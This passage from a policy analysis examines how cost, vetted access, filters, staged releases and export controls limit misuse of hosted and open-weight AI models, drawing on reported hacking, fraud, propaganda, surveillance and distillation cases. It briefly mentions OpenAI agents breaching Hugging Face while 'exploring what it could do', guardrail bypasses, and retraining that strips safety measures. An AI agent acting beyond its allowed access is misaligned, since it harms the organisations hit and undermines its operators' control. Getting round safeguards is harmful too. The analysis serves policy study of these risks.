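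An attacker with a stolen key spends almost nothing on inference because the victim pays. In the cost condition, c(b) is close to zero, and the attacker can continue only until the key stops working. Neither higher prices nor rules about who may buy chips would deter such an attacker, but a limit on the victim's account might, and so might a developer that noticed the change in use.

GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates, probably made the largest continuing use of inference for hacking. It targeted about fifty organisations and had Claude agents search around the clock for undiscovered flaws in security products. A lead agent often divided the work among many sub-agents. In one project, the group found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month.

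A rough calculation suggests that even this was affordable. An agent running nonstop at GPT-6.2 Astra's pace in AISI's tests would process about 3.4 billion tokens in a month, costing about $2,900 at the Opus rate. Ten agents would cost $29,000, or about $2,400 for each of a dozen findings. Some findings would be false, but the group could use each real one against many organisations. Of the hacking cases, this one best fits the idea of a harm that takes a lot of inference to produce and little to repeat.

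More computation did not always mean more harm. Anthropic observes that a human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, and that none of the operations depended on an entirely new kind of attack. The hackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and the company found no malicious hacking on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. By mid-2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short exercises, so someone whose account Anthropic banned could have continued at least the simpler parts of this work on downloaded weights.

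### Fraud, propaganda and surveillance

An app studio in China used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on over 20 dating apps, which charged users to keep talking to the personas. During two weeks in April 2026, the personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 real people, an average of at most 94 per person. If each user talked to one persona and every exchange added 200 tokens, as in the earlier fraud example, a conversation would take about 0.9 million tokens and the whole operation about 22 billion. That would cost $19,000 at the Opus rate or $112,000 at $5 per million.

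The studio needed large-scale inference to reach so many people, but it also needed real people for video calls and other tasks that Claude could not do. It had roughly one real profile for every three invented ones. A shortage of either workers or tokens could have limited the scheme.

Propaganda needed much less inference. A French advertising agency used Claude to write and rewrite political stories for about 70 fake news websites, which published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. At 5,000 tokens per article, they would have taken about 45 million tokens, which is less than AISI allows for one attempt at its simulated company network and would cost about $223 at $5 per million. Most of the articles that Anthropic identified attracted little response from real readers, which supports the earlier conclusion that audiences are harder to get than tokens.

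In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. A language model writes a dossier on any phone number an officer selects, so it doesn't have to read everyone's messages, and dossiers on a few thousand people might take little computation. The finished platform runs on local models, so Anthropic's ban ended the consultant's use of Claude but could not affect the surveillance.

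This is the clearest of Anthropic's cases in which private possession of a model mattered more than access to a hosted one. Anthropic does not name the local model, but it was most likely an open-weight one. The company discovered the project only because the consultant used Claude for the programming, and it would have had nothing to detect if he had used an open-weight model for that too.

### Research that could support biological weapons

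Anthropic describes five cases from 2026 in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons but could also have medical uses. Three cases concerned viruses and two concerned venoms and toxins. Anthropic does not accuse the scientists of intending harm, so the cases belong with neither the deliberate attacks nor the failed tests.

The incidents involved modest amounts of inference. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu over several weeks. If each message had 500 tokens, 3,000 messages would total 1.5 million tokens, about as many as the heaviest user in the laboratory trial with novices used. Anthropic's filters had confined this researcher to its weakest models, and the company thinks the help was mostly clerical. Another user had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the genus that includes the smallpox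 virus, in about an hour.

These people were trained scientists, a group the novice trial did not cover, and some had access to suitable laboratories. Their cases suggest that experts, like novices, can get what they want from a model without heavy inference. The cases do not show how much closer the experts came to a dangerous result, or whether runs of 50 million tokens would have helped more. Anthropic also searched 30 days of use that it linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

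Outsiders can check very little of this, because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and most of the biological agents. The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that the company's claims "cannot be verified". The complaint is fair, though Anthropic had a sensible reason to withhold the names, since the scientists may have done nothing wrong. The cases are better evidence that such researchers want to use Claude than that Claude helped them towards a weapon.

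### Heavy use to copy a model

The largest volumes Anthropic reports come from companies collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, and more than 23 million to Moonshot. Much of this traffic came through fraudulent accounts, and Anthropic detected it on its own service.

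Collecting training data for a general model does require many exchanges, although Anthropic says its own research produced large gains with fewer than these. It also found that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little about either subject. If so, blocking requests for exploits would not fully prevent the transfer of hacking skill.

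Anthropic also says that before GLM-5.3's release, Z.ai built hacking exercises and, after giving up on Fable because of its safeguards, collected solutions from another American company's leading model. This may partly explain GLM-5.3's strength in hacking. Anthropic competes with all these companies and produced its figures itself. But if its account is right, heavy use of a hosted model helped produce weights that anyone can now download.

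### What the record leaves out

Nearly all the deliberate cases come from Anthropic, which can see how people use Claude but not what they do with downloaded models. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million accounts banned in the first half of 2026 for violations of every kind, and Anthropic separately studied 832 accounts it had banned over one year for malicious hacking. The published case studies cover a small selection of these accounts, which the company chose because they were notable or new.

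Private use of open weights leaves no such log. Victims may notice a break-in, and investigators sometimes find traces of the model behind it, as did the researchers who concluded that Chinese hackers prefer DeepSeek. Often there is nothing to find. A simple calculation shows how misleading the number of known cases can be:

actual cases = reported cases / chance that a case comes to light

Suppose investigators report 20 cases on hosted models and two on open-weight models. If they detect one in five hosted cases but only one in a hundred open-weight cases, the true totals are 100 and 200. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so the small number of reported attacks with open weights is very weak evidence that attackers rarely use them.

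Incident reports probably also overstate how much inference is needed for misuse. A campaign against 40 organisations produces more victims and more suspicious traffic than one person who asks a few hundred questions, so it is more likely to be reported. Biology filters partly correct for this because they can flag a single request, but they can do so only on a hosted model.

Reports of failed tests also have gaps. Wijk and colleagues could investigate only a limited period, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the resulting report. The investigators also acknowledge that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

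### Defenders who needed open weights

Safeguards on hosted models can hinder people investigating an attack, which is why Hugging Face turned to open-weight models in July. Its investigators had to examine malicious code and commands, and filters can have trouble distinguishing an attacker from a victim when either submits such material. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was exploring what it could do. Investigators have to read an attacker's actions closely to make that kind of judgement.

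Open weights gave Hugging Face a tool that no other company could withdraw during an emergency. Unlike an attacker, a defender can also run the model on rented chips or its own without having to hide from the supplier. At the $40 an hour assumed earlier for an eight-chip server, running a model like GLM-5.2 privately for a day costs $960, which most companies could pay after a serious breach.

Larger investigations can cost far more. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of free API credits to study the attack, including about 1,300 agent records, and to run experiments. The total comes to roughly $300 per record. The records were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI also let them send requests at an unusually high rate. Without that access, a limit on large-scale inference would have slowed the investigators too.

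## What is known about each kind of restriction in use

Companies with the strongest hacking models mostly restrict who may use them. Under *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave 11 partners (including Apple, Google and Microsoft) and more than 40 other organisations access to Mythos Preview in April to find and repair flaws in important software. It did not offer the model to the public. By June about 200 organisations had access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

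### Vetted access to hosted models

In October the company moved these organisations into a larger scheme, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Individuals and organisations can apply for Defense Access, which relaxes the filters for work such as analysing malware. Only organisations can apply for Red Team Access, which lets up to 75 people develop exploits and carry out authorised attacks. Specialized Access, for testing systems such as power grids, allows at most 25 users, and Anthropic reviews the applications with the US government. Applicants have to prove their identity, and Anthropic normally keeps their data to look for misuse. Everyone else gets Fable, a public version with stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable and Mythos, the version for vetted users, share one underlying model.

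OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. Individuals can apply for its Blue tier if they verify their identity and sign in with a hardware security key. Blue members get fewer refusals from several models, but GPT-6 Astra's standard safeguards still apply to them. Only organisations can apply for the Red tier, which reduces Astra's refusals and adds models that OpenAI built for hacking. The most capable of these, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval.

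The evidence that such programmes help defenders comes mostly from the companies. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners were finding serious flaws faster than people could check and repair them. The effect on attackers is harder to measure. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Mythos or Fable, while hackers used its weaker models. This is consistent with vetting and filters working, but Anthropic's findings leave out any hacking it failed to detect.

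Restricted access also hinders defenders who are outside the programmes or in too low a tier. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that leading models often refused requests from many of them. Hugging Face had the same problem during its investigation.

The public versions depend on their safeguards. Anthropic said in June that outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Claims Journal (2026). A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets a model to answer most of the requests it should block. The testing did not rule out narrower methods, and within days the US government acted on a report of a bypass.

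### The order of June 2026

On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to Mythos or Fable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that a US company had warned officials about researchers who could get around the guardrails and reach the model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

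The department exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos restriction two weeks later. It lifted the whole order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to DW.

The department justified the order by treating the use of a model through an API as an export, although its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had said that using software remotely is not one. A customer with employees in Canada sued. Whatever the courts decide, the order had an immediate effect worldwide, which no government could have achieved with downloaded weights. It also took the models away from defenders.

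### Purpose and quantity

Both companies' published rules for these programmes restrict who may use a model, for what purpose and, in some tiers, how many people may use it. Neither set of rules mentions a limit on tokens. A limit of 75 users does not restrict how many agents each user can run.

Anthropic has even subsidized heavy use, promising Glasswing participants up to $100 million in credits for Mythos Preview, whose output tokens cost $125 per million, five times the price of Opus. If long runs also cost five times as much as they do with Opus, or about $4.25 per million tokens processed, the credits would buy roughly 24 trillion tokens, enough for about 235,000 runs of the length AISI allows for a simulated network attack. By November the output price for Mythos 5.2 was $40 per million, less than a third of the Preview's price. The cost of inference has therefore been falling for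 the people Anthropic trusts with its most dangerous model, and Anthropic relies on vetting them rather than on cost to restrict use.

A daily cap on tokens would slow a hacker with only one account, but it would do nothing about advice on weapons and would seriously hinder legitimate users. Suppose a developer limits each unverified account to 5 million tokens a day. A network intrusion of 73 million tokens, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra in AISI's hardened test, would take 15 days with one account but half a day with 30. The heaviest user in the laboratory trial with novices used 1.4 million tokens over eight weeks, or about 25,000 a day, and would never have noticed the cap. An ordinary programmer would notice it quickly, because an agent that works for 200 steps can process 20 million tokens.

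Shorter-lived API keys are a more targeted measure. Anthropic's programme requires members to replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will no longer accept long-lived keys. The hacktivist Anthropic caught in 2026 ran a month-long campaign on stolen keys. If every key had expired after a week, the hacktivist would have had to obtain new ones to continue. But the rule covers only members of the programme, and thieves can still use other customers' ordinary accounts.

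Much less is known about what bans achieve. Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it closes, but not how many banned users returned under another name or switched to an open-weight model. The companies it accused of distillation used thousands of fraudulent accounts, so a ban may hinder an organised group much less than an individual with one verified identity.

### Withholding weights and releasing them in stages

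When a developer keeps its weights private, others can get them only by stealing them. This protection lasts until someone publishes a comparable model, which in 2026 has usually taken four to eight months.

Some developers publish weights under a licence that forbids certain uses. Such a licence does little to stop people who are willing to break its terms. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open-weight models although the licence prohibited it.

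A developer can open access gradually instead of keeping the weights private or publishing them at once. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. In the green zone, the risk stays acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict or stage the release, for example by offering the model through an API while it decides whether to publish the weights. In the red zone, it should withhold the model. Because users can remove filters once the weights are published, a capability that would be tolerable in a hosted model may be too dangerous in an open one.

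The framework's example of a staged release is GLM-5.3. Z.ai first let vetted security partners test the model, then opened access more widely, and finally published the weights. Three of the framework's eight contributors work for Z.ai, so its account of the release is not independent. Staging gave defenders some time with the model before attackers could run it privately, but that advantage ended when the weights were published. It is difficult to tell whether the delay prevented any attacks.

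Testing before release can at least identify models that should be withheld. Tse and colleagues want developers to attack their own models as a capable opponent would, by retraining them and editing their weights, and to compare the result with what people can already get elsewhere. OpenAI did much of this for gpt-oss-120b. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that comparing each model with existing ones can miss how small increases in risk add up. If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 5% over the one before, the total rises by 63%.

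Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that developers had no common standard for deciding whether to release a model, so one company could publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act published the same month, provides part of one. It asks providers of open models with systemic risk to evaluate them, test them against attack and report serious incidents.

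### Safeguards that have to survive retraining

Most methods of making an open model refuse harmful requests fail soon after someone retrains it. A few harmful examples can be enough, and an attacker can have the model write them. Researchers have also tried "unlearning", which trains a model to forget dangerous knowledge. Tse and colleagues report that the best methods tend to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and that retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples has brought it back. Casper and colleagues count thousands of published text models whose makers retrained them to disable the safeguards. They think enough retraining can undo any safeguard, and that the realistic aim is to make such retraining expensive.

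The most promising approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data. In one of the studies Casper and colleagues review, filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, though it also discarded many harmless documents. Models trained on filtered data have resisted later attempts to teach them the missing subject better than models given safeguards after training. Filtering seems to work when it covers a whole scientific field, but not for simple habits such as rudeness or for very narrow topics. The version that OpenAI used for gpt-oss had little effect. In hacking, it may be impossible to remove the information attackers need without also removing what defenders need.

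Extra inference might partly undo this protection. A user can give a filtered model textbooks and papers, or let it search the web. A 300,000-word book is about 400,000 tokens, which fits in the context window of Kimi K3. Salvatore Sanfilippo (antirez), the creator of the Redis database, thinks that a limited context window is still a strong barrier for a model that never studied the field. Tse and colleagues are less confident, because filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone supplies. Researchers could test this by giving filtered and unfiltered models the same documents and varying the token budget. If long runs closed most of the gap between the two kinds of model, filtering would protect only against people who could not afford such runs.

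In the cost condition, protection against retraining raises F, the fixed cost of access, but doesn't change the cost of each attempt. If undoing a safeguard cost $1 million, few individuals could afford it. But a group that paid could publish the altered weights, and F would fall to almost nothing for everyone else. Some researchers are trying to avoid this by training a model in separable parts, so that the developer can release it without the part that has the dangerous skill. So far they have shown this only with small models.

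### Who can afford the largest open models

Rental prices only partly support Tse and colleagues' claim that the risk from the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. At the rates assumed earlier, $40 an hour for GLM-5.3 and $80 an hour for a compressed Kimi K3, someone with an ordinary income could rent the hardware for an evening. They could also pay far less to use the model through a company that already hosts it.

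Retraining is more expensive, but the cost depends on the method. Adjusting every weight commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, to store the weights, the corrections to them and some running averages. A model with 700 billion weights therefore needs 11,200 gigabytes, or about 80 H200s, which cost $9,600 a day. K3 needs about 320 chips, which cost $38,000 a day. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular shortcut, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers, so it needs little more memory than running the model. Tse and colleagues themselves include skilled developers with a single machine and LoRA among the people who could modify an open model.

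So the claim holds for fully retraining the largest models and for campaigns with thousands of targets, but not for running a model against one target or using a version that someone else has already modified. For many would-be attackers, a lack of skill is probably a bigger obstacle than the cost of renting compute.

### Export controls on chips

The main compute restrictions in force are American export controls, which require a licence to send advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing licence applications to send chips such as the H200 to China case by case, after normally refusing them. The rule in the Federal Register (2026) limits total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the amount shipped to US customers.

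Buyers also have to check their own customers. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), an importer who rents out the chips must keep prohibited users from reaching them remotely, and the exporter must name the intended remote users in certain countries. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* adds that the company renting out the chips may not pass weights trained on them to a user not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. In May, BIS confirmed that companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo need a licence even for their operations elsewhere, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

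The largest gap in export controls is that a Chinese company may be able to rent chips over the internet while they stay in an approved country, since BIS has traditionally not treated remote use as an export. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over such rentals. The House passed it 369 to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but it had not become law by the end of June 2026.

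These rules limit companies and governments that want many chips, but hardly affect a hacker who needs one server. For example, if American customers bought a million H200s, the January rule would allow up to 500,000 to go to China, enough for 62,500 servers that could each run GLM-5.3. A criminal in a country without restrictions can rent chips like anyone else.

The controls may reduce misuse indirectly, by slowing the training of models that developers then release. The evidence for this is mixed. Chinese companies released K3 and GLM-5.3 while the controls were in force, but nobody can observe how good those models would have been without the controls. Smuggling, renting compute abroad and distillation weaken the effect.

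### What a cloud provider can see

A company that rents out chips knows who pays, which chips the customer uses and for how long. It can usually also measure power consumption and network traffic. It normally cannot read the model's inputs and outputs, because the customer controls the software and may encrypt the data. A company that offers an open-weight model through its own API could filter requests as closed developers do, since every request passes through its system, but whether it does so is a commercial choice.

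Large training runs are fairly easy to recognise from the outside because thousands of chips work together for weeks and exchange data constantly. Regulators have mostly concentrated on these runs. For example, a warning sign that BIS published for American cloud companies in January 2025 concerned foreign-owned customers who train an advanced model and take the weights away, according to Faegre Drinker (2025). An intrusion that runs on one server for 15 hours is harder to recognise because it looks like a small firm testing a chatbot.

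The large number of innocent customers makes such jobs even harder to find. Suppose 100,000 customers rent an eight-chip server for a day, and ten of them are attackers. A screening method that catches 90% of attackers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would produce nine correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. The provider would have to investigate every alarm without being able to read the data.

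Identity checks avoid this problem because they happen before the job starts. They can exclude people on sanctions lists and discourage those who fear that the police will later ask for records. They would miss someone with a clean history, a stolen identity or a model small enough to run at home. They also work only if most providers do them, since an attacker can use any provider that doesn't.

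### Thresholds based on training compute

Legal thresholds for training compute determine which models get attention. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, and a US executive order that President Trump revoked in 2025 set a reporting threshold at 10^26. Caparelli Piochi argues in *The Inference Gap* that training compute no longer predicts what a model can do, because users can improve its results with more inference. DeepSeek-R1 took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations to train, roughly a third of the EU threshold, yet matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1.

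By Ord's rule of thumb, a model of R1's size would need about 4.5 times the usual inference to perform like a model at the EU threshold (10^(0.456/0.7), where 0.456 is the gap in orders of magnitude). An ordinary user could easily run that much inference.

Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget a user can set for a single call, test dangerous capabilities at that budget, and keep records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. Testing at several budgets is the most useful of these ideas, because AISI's hacking results depend heavily on the number of tokens. A limit per call would miss most of what an agent does, since 10,000 calls of 10,000 tokens each add up to 100 million tokens without any call being large. Developers who release open weights can only recommend a budget in the documentation, as Caparelli Piochi acknowledges, and users can ignore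 it.

A legal threshold for inference would be difficult to set. A run of 100 million tokens with K3 takes about 2 × 10^19 operations, so reaching the EU's training threshold would take 500,000 such runs. A limit low enough to cover one intrusion would also cover much ordinary programming.

### The dispute of July 2026

The release of Kimi K3 in July started a public argument about these questions. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the Trump administration was considering measures against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of distillation. On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, published a letter supporting open weights. Google and OpenAI signed it within days, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories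 by early August.

NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) says that open models make AI cheaper, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. It acknowledges that nobody can control the weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that attackers will have advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable ability. It adds that outsiders can examine an open model for flaws, whereas a few closed ones could fail or be breached without anyone outside noticing. It asks the government to avoid premature restrictions and give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power.

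Amodei replied three days later on Anthropic's website that the company had never called for a ban on open weights. He wrote that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop misuse, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. His main worry is that an authoritarian state will build the most powerful AI, and he expects chip controls to reduce misuse only indirectly.

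The two sides agree on more than the publicity suggested. Their main disagreement is over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more, especially in biology, where someone might turn a virus into a weapon quickly while a vaccine takes years to produce and distribute. He would use tests to decide the question for each model. Both sides also have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Neither side relies on the cost of inference to prevent misuse.

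Sanfilippo, who also believes AI may soon be very dangerous, considers open weights the mildest of its risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading laboratory, while staff test a new model. A closed model is only a few terabytes of data, so one insider could leak it before anyone had prepared for its abilities. By contrast, developers release open models after testing them and after similar models have been on sale for some time. He also complains that volunteers who maintain open-source software cannot find all its bugs if they are outside the access programmes. He wants an international body, rather than each company, to judge whether a model is safe.

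The breach of Hugging Face supports his point about laboratories, because the agents belonged to OpenAI. It provides less evidence about deliberate misuse. His comparison with leaks is weaker, because open releases happen every few months, while as of December 2025 Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of a leading model's weights. The similar models already on sale also had filters and a developer who could close accounts, and the open versions have neither.

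A third position is to wait. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* predicts that open weights will eventually become too dangerous but opposes spending political effort on a ban now. Its author expects AI to make attacks slightly worse before it makes them catastrophic, and governments to act after the first serious case. He concedes that attempts at bioterrorism are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that this warning might never come. A ban after the first attack would also stop new releases but could not remove the copies people already had. Governments would then have to rely on controlling hosting services and chips, but those controls would not reach models that run on a home computer.

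### Restrictions by type of actor

The table roughly rates how much each restriction hinders three types of actor. The entries for hosted models are based partly on observed misuse, while the others rely more on tests, prices and the wording of the rules.

| Restriction | Lone individual | Criminal group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting users of the strongest hosted models | Strong, unless the person steals an account | Moderate; the group may use stolen accounts or a front company | Moderate at best; the state can set up convincing companies |
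| Filters and bans on public hosted models | Moderate; a good enough open model is an alternative | Weak to moderate; many accounts reduce the effect | Weak for states that can run their own models |
| Token caps on hosted models | Slows long intrusions; no effect on short advice | Weak; the group can divide the work among accounts | Weak |
| Withholding weights | Strong until a comparable open model appears | Strong until a comparable open model appears | Moderate; the state may steal weights or train its own model |
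| Staged release of weights | Delays private use | Delays private use | Delays private use; little effect if the state has a similar model |
| Filtering training data | Possibly strong in biology; doubtful in hacking | Moderate; the group may retrain the model or find a modified copy | Weak; the state can supply the missing data |
| Export controls on chips | Almost none | Weak; the group can rent chips | Moderate for large-scale use by the targeted countries; weak for single attacks |
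| Customer checks by cloud companies | Moderate for models too large for a home computer; none for smaller ones | Weak for one attack; moderate for long campaigns | Weak if the state owns data centres |
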